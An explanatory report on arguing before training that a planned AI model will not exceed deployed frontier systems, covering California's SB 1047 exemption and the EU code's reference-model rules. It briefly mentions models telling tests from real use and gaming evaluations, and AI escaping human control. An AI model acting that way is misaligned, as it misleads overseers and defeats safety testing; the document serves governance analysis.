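# Arguing that a planned AI model will not exceed frontier systems already deployed

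## What the argument claims and what it must show

In AI safety assessment, a comparative argument is the argument that a planned model poses no materially new risk because it will not exceed a model already deployed and studied. A developer makes this argument before training begins, when there is no model to test. The only evidence is the planned budget of chips and data, the training method, and what people have learned from earlier models. The developer picks one of those earlier models as the reference model and commits to staying within the inputs used to train it. A reviewer (a regulator, an outside auditor, or a committee inside the company) must then decide whether that commitment is enough to let the training run go ahead.

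*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI that borrows from aircraft certification, argues for review before training instead of only testing afterwards, because once a model exists, someone can steal it, and its developer can use it internally before any outsider has examined it. Under the proposal, an applicant would file the model's design and data, a training schedule, the planned safety and security measures, and predictions of how well the model will perform at set points during training. The regulator would examine the predictions most closely. A comparative argument is a modest kind of prediction, since the applicant claims only that the new model will be able to do no more than a model people already know.

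### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A finished model can also use extra computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers. According to the report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and this extra computation, and less from making models larger. An applicant who compares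 only the two models' pre-training runs therefore leaves out a growing share of what makes a model capable.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Certified Safe* would send training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP to review, a figure taken from a 2023 US executive order. Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before the run, an outsider can verify it, and it correlates strongly with risk. It does not include the computation used to run the model after training, and it does not measure how well the developer uses the training operations. Gopher, the best model of 2021 on a standard multiple-choice test, had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By late 2023, Mistral-7B beat it with 7 billion. Parameters are not compute, but the example shows why a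 comparison has to cover data and method as well as scale.

### The form of the argument

Safety engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until persuaded otherwise. Buhl and colleagues focus mostly on deployment but note that a safety case could also inform the decision whether to begin a training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the AI literature for focusing on deployment, because established practice in other industries is to build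 the case during development too. A case made before training would be normal by the standards of aviation.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments they found into types. One type is the comparative argument, which in its simplest form is that system X is similar to system Y, Y is safe, and therefore X is safe. Lee and colleagues distinguish comparison by measurement, where X scores no worse than Y on the same tests, from comparison by analogy. Before training, X has no scores, so the applicant can only argue by analogy. Analogies weaken as systems become less alike. Lee and colleagues' example is a very easy case, in which a diagnostic tool has the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface differs. A new training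 run is a much bigger change than a new interface, so the applicant has to explain why the similarity carries over, which takes four premises.

1. The reference model's risk is known and acceptable.
2. The planned run's compute, data and method stay within those of the reference model.
3. Those inputs bound capability, so that a run within them will not yield a materially more capable model.
4. Equal capability, with equal safeguards and equal use, means no materially greater risk.

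In this report, safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model's capabilities, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, and protecting its weights (the learned parameters) from theft.

### What happens when a premise is false

If the reference model's risk is unacceptable or unknown, the other three premises can all be true and the applicant will have shown only that the new model is no worse than something bad or unexamined. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims frequently rest on a baseline system without stating whether anyone ever established that system's safety. Clean test results alone do not establish that a reference model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.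 A period of real deployment provides evidence that tests cannot, so the argument calls for a reference model that has been both deployed and studied.

If the run does not stay within the reference model's inputs, the comparison fails and the applicant needs a different argument, though the planned model is not necessarily dangerous. Of the four premises, this one is the easiest to check because spending at this scale is hard to hide, though a developer could still lie about it or change the plan halfway. A run can also satisfy the premise on paper but not in substance, for example by using less compute than the reference model while depending on a new architecture. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator return such runs to review because of their "unique or novel features", a phrase from aircraft certification. An applicant has records of its own earlier models but may have to guess at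 the inputs to a competitor's, since outsiders know little about how the most advanced models were developed.

Premise 3, that inputs bound capability, is the argument's main scientific claim. If it is false, the applicant can keep every promise about compute, data and method and still end up with a more capable model. The evidence is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that developers can predict a model's aggregate loss (its average error on the training task) before training, but that individual capabilities sometimes appear in jumps that can't be predicted this way. It also describes work in which capabilities generally emerged at similar stages across training runs, though some runs differed substantially. The jumps are arguably less of a concern here because they make it hard to forecast the capabilities of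 models larger than any yet built, whereas a comparative argument concerns a scale that at least one run has already reached. The variation between runs is directly relevant to the argument, as is any change in data or method that looks small in the application.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is the clearest way for a model to become more capable than its training compute would suggest. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An applicant who counts operations but ignores where the data came from could therefore use far less compute than a weak reference model took and still produce a much more capable model. The same report adds that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing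 teacher model. The bound may therefore still hold if the reference model is at least as capable as the teacher.

Finally, a model can increase risk even if it is no more capable than the reference model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period and concludes that a model's risk may change when the conditions of its deployment change. For example, accidents such as harmful health advice are likely to increase with the number of users, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Premise 4 therefore requires equal safeguards and equal use as well as equal capability. An applicant who plans to publish a model's weights does not meet this premise if the reference model is available only through a monitored service.

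All four premises must hold. A reviewer who treats them as independent and is 90 percent confident in each should be only about 66 percent confident in the conclusion ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). With 95 percent confidence in each, that rises to about 81 percent. The premises are probably not quite independent, since a careless developer is likely to be wrong about several of them together, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

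### Inputs, capability and risk

Supporters and critics of this argument often fail to distinguish three claims: that the planned model's inputs are no greater than those of deployed frontier systems, that its capability is no greater, and that its risk is no greater. Only the claim about inputs can be checked directly before training, using purchase records, data inventories and the training plan. The claim about capability can be tested once the model exists; until then, it is an inference from the inputs that relies on premise 3. The claim about risk also depends on who will use the model, for what, and with which safeguards, so testing the model alone cannot settle it.

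An inefficient training run may also use more compute than the reference model did and still produce a weaker model. A rule that limits inputs would then block a harmless project. A reviewer should therefore establish which claim an application supports. "We will use no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP" is a claim about inputs, and it supports a claim about risk only with two further premises.

### Absolute and marginal risk

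Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without AI or one with today's models. If $R$ stands for expected harm, then

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{baseline plus the new model}) - R(\text{baseline}).$$

The conclusion of a comparative argument is about marginal risk, which is the risk the planned model would add when the reference model is already deployed. Only premise 1 addresses absolute risk, so if an applicant drops it, the remaining claim could be true at any level of danger.

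The argument depends heavily on the baseline, and there is no agreed one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI measuring help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. A model could add a great deal of risk by either standard but none to a world that already has an equally capable model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from sharks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the level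 of harm without language models as its baseline, but notes that scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no such baseline.

### The difference from an argument from inability

A developer may instead argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, even if someone tries to make it do so. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case built on this inability argument, in which the developer sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and presents evidence that the system does not cross them. The argument does not depend on what other models can do.

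Arguments from inability and from comparison can give opposite answers. If a model outdoes every predecessor but stays below all the red lines, the inability argument succeeds and the comparison argument fails. If a model equals a dangerous one, the inability argument fails, but the comparison argument might still succeed if society has judged the dangerous model acceptable with its safeguards in place. This second situation already arises in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 multiple developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. As arguments from inability become harder to make, developers have more reason to argue from comparison, and reviewers have more reason to ask about the reference model's safeguards.

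### Who would judge it, and why they might want to

No international body licenses training runs, so the written versions of the comparative argument come from legislation such as California's proposed SB 1047, the European Union's code of practice, and the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they assess and limit severe risks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, urged the Security Council on 23 September 2026 to have advanced AI licensed like other critical technologies (Stanciuc, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, 2026). The same week, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In November, governments, researchers and companies pledged to test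 the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026), but this falls short of licensing.

The best reason to accept the argument is that expert review is scarce. Approval schemes need skilled people and money to examine each application properly and reasonably fast, and *Certified Safe* relies on its compute threshold to exempt most projects from review. It also concedes that better algorithms could bring many more firms and products over the threshold, until there are too many applications to manage. Many of those training runs would presumably repeat what others had already done. A comparison with deployed models could exempt the repeats, and the cutoff for exemption would rise with the frontier, meaning here the highest capability among released models.

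*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. According to the framework, a release that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, while one that exceeds the most capable closed models warrants the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A reviewer who sorts training runs this way will sometimes clear one that deserved a closer look. Such mistakes are easier to accept if someone tests the finished model before release, and harder if the developer can start using it internally on the day training ends.

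## Stating the claim: California's proposed exemption for weaker models

In 2024, California legislators wrote a version of the comparative argument into a bill. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large AI models to secure them, write a safety plan and test for dangerous capabilities. Between February and June, the text also would have exempted a developer from most of these duties if the planned model would be no more capable than a suitable reference model. The developer could claim the exemption before training. The bill never became law, but its drafters had to define precisely some points that an informal version of the argument can leave vague.

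### Which models the bill covered

As introduced on 7 February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024, and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks (standard tests of model ability). Nobody was thought to have trained a model that large. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, includes a statement by Wiener that the largest models so far had been trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP. He said safety tests suggested that those models had no hazardous capabilities yet, but gave warning signs that much larger models might.

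On 5 June Wiener dropped the clause about similar performance and added a cost test. As amended, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and that compute would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the change was a response to critics who feared the law would soon cover smaller developers.

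The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that the cost test would loosen the law over time, because $100 million buys more compute as chips get cheaper. He cited a rough estimate that $10^{26}$ FLOP already cost only $70 million. At that price, a developer could use about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and stay outside the law. The cost test also affected the exemption, because an uncovered model could serve as the reference model. The earlier wording limited uncovered models to those weaker than what $10^{26}$ FLOP could produce in 2024, while the June wording let them be as capable as $100 million of compute could make them.

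### What counted as a hazardous capability

A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to help cause an extreme harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The extreme harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a human did them; and other threats of comparable severity.

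That last condition is a test of marginal risk. Until June, the baseline was a world with no covered models, so a developer might have been responsible for help that any harmless large model could also give. The June text changed the baseline to a world that included the exempt models. Mowshowitz welcomed the change, but it made the definition circular, because a model qualified for the exemption if it lacked hazardous capabilities, and whether it lacked them depended on which models qualified. The definition works if developers compare each new model with those already exempt.

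The bill counted a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. Its definition of "posttraining modification" included further training, as the term usually does, but also giving the model tools, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. The applicant therefore had to predict what the model might be able to do after other people modified it, which is harder than predicting its scores when training ends. The bill contained no instruction on whether to modify the reference model in the same way, though a fair comparison would modify both.

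### The two permitted comparisons

A developer could claim the exemption if the planned model would be no more capable than either of these:

- an uncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities"
- another model that already held the exemption.

Using an uncovered model as the reference would mainly help a developer whose training run was expensive relative to the resulting model's capabilities, perhaps because the model was for a narrow field or the training method was inefficient. With an exempt model as the reference, one developer would do the hard work of testing a new, larger model and showing that it had no hazardous capability, and developers of weaker models could then cite that result. The text set no limit on how many exemptions could be chained together, each relying on the one before. It also did not require the reference model to be deployed, or even finished,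 since a developer could hold an exemption before training began.

The exemption used a comparison to prove that the planned model could not do these things. If the reference model cannot do them and the planned model will be no more capable, the planned model cannot do them either. A model that matched a dangerous one would not have been exempt, however long the dangerous model had been on the market. This requirement is stricter than the general comparative argument. It also relies less on premise 4, the step from equal capability to equal risk, because safeguards and numbers of users matter less for a model that cannot cause the harm at all.

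The text did not include premise 2, that the run stays within the reference model's inputs. The applicant would presumably have relied mainly on compute, data and method as evidence, but the claim was about capability.

### How the wording changed

| Version (2024) | Name | Forecast required | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Positive safety determination | Lower performance than the reference model on all relevant benchmarks | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
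| 8 April | Positive safety determination | The same, and no greater general capability | Unchanged |
| 16 April | Limited duty exemption | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 5 June | Limited duty exemption | Lower benchmark performance (probably), and equal or lesser general capability | "Provide reasonable assurance" that there is none |

The February test relied on benchmarks alone, but a model can trail on every common benchmark and still be better at something none of them measures. By 8 April, the California Legislature's text included the phrase "general capability", which would have caught some of those cases, though no version defined it.

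The California Legislature's 16 April text renamed the exemption and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could ignore the exemption and carry out the full set of duties.

The change from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance" matters more for a forecast than for a test result. Before training, an applicant can give good reasons to expect a weak model but can hardly rule out a stronger one. The June text added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but it gave no numerical threshold.

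The benchmark test probably remained after the June amendments, since Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause account shows changes only to the words about general capability. But the test made little sense by then, because it referred to the benchmarks relevant to the definition of a covered model, and the same amendments had removed benchmarks from that definition.

### One applicant's path through the procedure

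Suppose the June text had become law, and a company called Alder plans a training run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP costing $140 million. The bill covers the planned model. A rival, Birch, has already trained a model with three times as much compute, tested it, found no hazardous capability and obtained the exemption. Alder chooses Birch's model as its reference and proceeds as follows.

1. Alder forecasts what its model will be able to do, with a reasonable safety margin and an allowance for changes after training. It must take account of industry best practice and of official guidance, including any from the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.
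2. Alder sends the Division a certificate that states the basis for its claim, under penalty of perjury. It doesn't have to wait for approval.
3. Alder trains the model. Without the exemption, it would first have needed protections against theft, a way to shut the model down, and a detailed safety and security protocol.

Training ends on 1 September. Ten days later, Alder's engineers find that the model writes software better than Birch's does. Under the bill's rule for good-faith errors, which was already in the 20 March version, Alder has 30 days from the end of training, until 1 October, to report the mistake. It must also stop operating the model until it has met the duties it skipped. If it does both, the rule treats it as having complied. Alder can then test the model under its new protocol and claim the exemption again if the tests support it.

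This was a sensible way to treat an honest forecast that turned out wrong, but it had gaps. The deadline ran from the end of training, even if nobody had noticed a problem. If a customer discovered the extra capability in November, Alder would already have missed the deadline. The exemption would then give Alder no protection if it was "unreasonable", meaning that Alder had overlooked a risk or a weakness in its testing that another developer or a standards body had already identified. The text was less clear about reasonable mistakes that were discovered late.

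The bill also required capability testing at the end of training only for models that were not already exempt. Alder would have had a general duty to re-evaluate its model from time to time, and a motive to look for errors while it could still report them safely. But it would have had no specific duty to run the tests that would reveal those errors, and nothing to report if it did not look for them.

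Security seems the hardest gap to repair. For the whole run and up to 30 days afterwards, Alder could hold a model more capable than anyone had approved, without the protections that the bill required for such models. If someone stole a copy in August, stopping the model on 1 October would not affect the stolen copy.

Alder would in effect have reviewed itself. The Division would have received the certificate, and the state's Attorney General could have sued over a violation. The penalty for a first offence would have been up to 10 percent of the compute cost, or $14 million for Alder.

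### What the text left open

The April text referred to benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks qualified, and Wiener promised more clarity. The June text gave the Division until 1 July 2026 to issue guidance on benchmarks for the exemption. The word "all" was a problem whichever benchmarks were chosen, because a model far behind the reference overall would fail the test if it beat the reference on a single benchmark, perhaps by chance.

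The text also gave no method for proving a forecast. As Wiener acknowledged to the Senate Judiciary Committee, training compute predicts a model's average performance better than its performance on any individual task, and a test that requires lower scores on every benchmark depends on individual tasks. "General capability" is closer to the average and so probably easier to forecast, but an applicant would have had to swear to a claim based on a term that nobody had defined.

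Finally, Alder would have needed to know a lot about Birch's model. It could look up published scores, and could run its own tests if Birch sold access. The bill gave it no right to see Birch's training records or the evidence behind Birch's exemption, and required the Division to publish summaries of developers' certification reports but not the reports themselves. A company comparing a new model with its own earlier one would not have had this problem. The exemption would therefore probably have been easiest to use for large developers that had already built several models, even though its best justification was that it spared developers who were catching up.

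### The debate and the removal

Mowshowitz argued that the exemption was an easy way to deal with the harmless models that any compute threshold will catch. A developer whose model was less capable than the most capable non-hazardous model would only have had to point that out. The full burden would have fallen on the few developers whose models were more capable than any already shown to be harmless.

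The main opponent was the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), which called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible and wanted the issue left to the federal government. Its coalition called the safety determination a catch-22 because a developer has to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it until it had determined that the model was safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only required a developer to determine whether it could make the claim. A developer that could not make the claim could still train the model with the protections in place. The committee expected most developers to be in that position.

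The committee was right about what the bill required. The coalition also ignored the comparisons the bill permitted, which were meant to let a developer make the claim without a finished model to test. But the coalition's objection does apply to a developer at the frontier, who has no stronger exempt model to compare its model with and would have to show in advance that an unprecedented model is harmless.

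The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 with the exemption still in it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then removed the exemption. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, the committee repeated the catch-22 objection and found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". It added that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, so completely exempting some of them made little sense.

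This second reason is weaker than it looks, because a compute threshold is a rough guide to which models might be dangerous, and better evidence about a particular model can reasonably override it. The committee accepted much of this elsewhere in its analysis. It wrote that $10^{26}$ FLOP models might turn out to be harmless, and that rigorous testing of them might make no sense once far larger models existed. Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. That would also have relieved followers, but only when the regulator acted, and it would have applied to every developer at once. The advantage was that no developer could have exempted itself based on its own forecast.

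LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version dated 20 June, two days after the hearing. Under the committee's changes, a developer well behind the frontier could still have argued that its model was too weak to cause the listed harms. But it would have had to write the full safety protocol before training and, from 2028, get a certificate from an outside auditor before release. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) records that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The exemption had been removed three months earlier, so the veto was not a judgement on it.

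## Choosing the reference model: the European code's rules

California's bill would have let a developer compare its planned model with one it might know little about. The European Union's rules are stricter on this point. They make up Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

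The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. Most of those models would presumably be well behind the frontier, and comparing them with an older model could save a lot of work.

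### The conditions

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set conditions for both models in the comparison. An existing model can be a "safe reference model" if it meets all of these:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication. Alternatively, it has gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has received the report.
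2. The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and into the tools and access it has.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The company has identified the new model's risks and does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could come about.
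2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, an allowance that could add up over successive models.
3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

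The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty when it judges the benchmark scores, the known differences and its visibility into the reference model. The code requires this margin to be "sufficiently wide" but does not specify a size.

These conditions cover most of the general comparative argument. The requirements for the reference model correspond to premise 1, that the model's risk is known and acceptable. The condition on known differences covers method and safeguards but does not directly limit compute or data. Premise 3, that inputs limit capability, has no counterpart because the code relies on test scores instead.

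Unlike California's exemption, the code allows the reference model to have dangerous capabilities, as long as safeguards keep its risk acceptable. A new model with similar capabilities could therefore qualify if its own safeguards are about as good.

A company has to make the comparison separately for each risk. The code lists four that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose Alder, the company in the California example, has a new model that is better than its predecessor at breaking into computer systems but no better at biology. Alder could claim the status for biological risk but not for cyberattacks. The appendix doesn't require the same reference model for every risk, so Alder could compare its model with one predecessor for biology and another for manipulation.

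### What the status changes

| Duty that the status removes | What the status must cover |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | The risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The risk in question |
| An updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a company's most capable models | Every risk identified for the model |
| A public summary of the report on the model | The model |
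| A public summary of the company's safety framework | All of the company's models |

Outside evaluation is probably the most demanding of these duties. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and evaluators may need the model version with the fewest safeguards. If Alder's status covers only biological risk, Alder must still have outsiders test the model's hacking ability and, if the model is one of its most capable, provide the six-monthly updates.

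The company must still assess the model's risks, monitor it after release, report serious incidents and file a Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. In that report it must justify its choice of reference model and show that the new model meets each condition. The AI Office does not have to agree before the model goes on sale. The company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report, which need not include the justification for the status.

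This creates a weakness in the scheme. The company runs the benchmarks, decides which differences matter and concludes that it does not need an outside evaluator, who would be the person most likely to find a mistake in that work.

The code uses a different comparison for protection against theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, whether or not that downloadable model is safe. The reasoning is purely about marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. Appendix 2 is more demanding because it also requires the reference model's own risk to be acceptable.

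The reference model could lose its status because of new evidence of danger, or because the company no longer has enough information about it. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete all the work it skipped. The code classes the reference model and the new model as "similar", so a serious incident or near miss involving the reference model is a reason to update the new model's Model Report. If the new model's risk turns out to be unacceptable, the company must act even during the six months, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

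### What a company can establish before training

The reference model already exists, so an applicant can check all the conditions for it before training the planned model. The applicant can also start work on the risk scenarios and list the planned changes in architecture, tools and safeguards.

The benchmark condition requires test results from a trained model. Before training, an applicant can only forecast those results, so a regulator who wanted to use Appendix 2 to approve training runs would have to accept a forecast and require the tests later. The code already calls for lighter evaluations at set points during development, such as when a run reaches a given amount of compute. These could show that a forecast was going wrong before the run ended.

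Suitable benchmarks may also be scarce. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission, describes safety benchmarks as still in development, with separate initiatives emerging for the different risks in the code. Without a good test for manipulation, for instance, an applicant cannot make a useful forecast about it.

The condition covers only "known" differences, so it is easier to meet early on, when the company knows less, or if the company has looked less carefully. The safety margin is meant to correct for this, but the company sets the margin itself.

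### Why visibility favours a company's own models

The code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into the reference model if it developed the model itself, or if it has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Competitors will rarely share that much, so companies will find it easiest to compare a new model with one of their own.

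A company could still try to show that it knows enough about a rival's model from published reports and its own tests. But it would need a wider safety margin, which lowers the limit on the new model's capabilities. Suppose Alder can establish only that Birch's model would score between 60 and 70 on a test of hacking ability. Alder then has to keep its own model at or below 60, even if Birch's would actually score 70.

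Published results may not narrow the range much. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that companies pay less consistent attention to uses outside standard release, such as programmes that give trusted customers special access. A rival's published score could therefore describe a version of the model with different safeguards from the one Alder wants to match. This matters more because the code's glossary treats a comparison between models as a comparison between single versions. A fair comparison would match the versions' tools and safeguards, but the code does not specify how to pair them.

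Models with downloadable weights are a partial solution. Anyone can test them, and can modify them to see what they do without safeguards. But the weights do not reveal the training data, and the original developer cannot easily monitor copies running on other people's computers. A company might therefore know what such a model can do but not how people have used it.

A company has good reasons to prefer one of its own models as the reference. It has the training records, the old test results and the people who built the model, and it can run new tests on both models under the same conditions. But a company may not fully understand a model it built, and if its tests missed a dangerous capability in the old model, the same tests may well miss it in the new one.

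Like California's exemption, the rule favours established developers. Such a developer could compare a new model with the one it released last year, while a newcomer training the same model would have only its own smaller, earlier models to cite.

The AI Office could help because it receives Model Reports from many companies. It could in principle tell Alder that Birch's model was an acceptable reference for a particular risk without revealing confidential details. But it would need comparable reports and timely access to the models. The EU had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's strongest model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

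### Whether being on the market shows safety

Models on sale before the code's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through its full assessment. The rule sets no minimum time on the market, so even a model released a week earlier qualifies. The date was probably a practical choice, since without it companies would have had no reference models until they had completed the new assessments.

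A release date before the code is weak evidence that a model is safe. The code requires only that there be no reasonable grounds to believe an older model's risk is unacceptable, so a model that nobody has examined closely could qualify. A model released before the code with extra safeguards against biological misuse could also qualify, but any case for its safety would depend on those safeguards continuing to work.

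Newer models need a full assessment, which is better evidence than a date. But the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, and the AI Office only needs to have received the report. A company could use a model as a reference soon after launch, before there is any record of how it performs in public. It could also use a model it has since withdrawn from sale. The new model would then bring back a risk that was no longer present, so it would add marginal risk even if it were only as risky as the reference model.

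### What a clean record can prove

A company may point out that its reference model has been on the market for a year without a catastrophe. To see what this is worth, suppose that severe incidents happen independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The probability of no incidents in $T$ years of comparable exposure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the rate:

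$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

After one year without a severe incident, the upper bound on the rate is about three incidents a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to show that. For a model released seven weeks before the code was published, the bound at publication was about 22 a year. Lowering the bound to one incident per hundred years would take 300 years without a severe incident.

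The same weakness appears if the reviewer starts with an opinion about the risk. Suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to cause catastrophes at a rate of 0.1 or 0.001 a year. A year without a catastrophe is about 90 percent likely in the first case and 99.9 percent likely in the second. After one such year, she should lower her probability for the more dangerous case only from 50 percent to about 48 percent, even though the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

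A clean record is much more informative about common harms than about catastrophic misuse. If 100 million people use a model for a year and a certain kind of injury never occurs, the upper bound on its rate is about three injuries per 100 million user-years, assuming someone would have noticed them. For catastrophic misuse, the number of users matters less than the number of capable people who tried to cause a catastrophe, and that number may be close to zero. Ordinary conversations, however many there are, do not test the safeguards against a determined attacker.

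Pooling several models helps a little. Twenty comparable models with one incident-free year each provide 20 model-years, which lowers the bound to 0.15 incidents per model-year. But the models have to be similar in capability, safeguards and use, and the company must count all of them, not only those with good records. If it had ten models that each caused an average of three severe incidents a year, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of them had none in a given year. Choosing that model as the reference would make it look safer than it is.

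The formula also assumes that people notice every incident. If they detect only half, the bound after one clean year doubles to six. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Records from before July 2025 are even harder to interpret because they predate the code's reporting commitments. A clean record can also miss harms that take time to appear. If it takes two years for someone to turn a model's advice into a weapon, a model released last year has no useful record on that risk.

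Near misses could provide more evidence, since they should be more common than disasters. The code asks companies to take them into account. If one dangerous situation in 50 led to a severe incident, a year without any such situation would give an upper bound of about 0.06 severe incidents a year. But the figure of one in 50 would need evidence, and there may be none for a new kind of catastrophe.

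An applicant will usually want the most capable reference model that qualifies, because it sets the highest ceiling. But that model is also likely to be among the newest, with the shortest record. For rare catastrophes, time on the market adds little evidence, so the case for the reference model has to rest mainly on tests of its capabilities and safeguards.

### Use and guidance so far

In August 2025, soon after the code appeared, METR (2025) released a template safety framework for companies to work from. It has a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". METR described the template as example language, not necessarily its view of an ideal framework.

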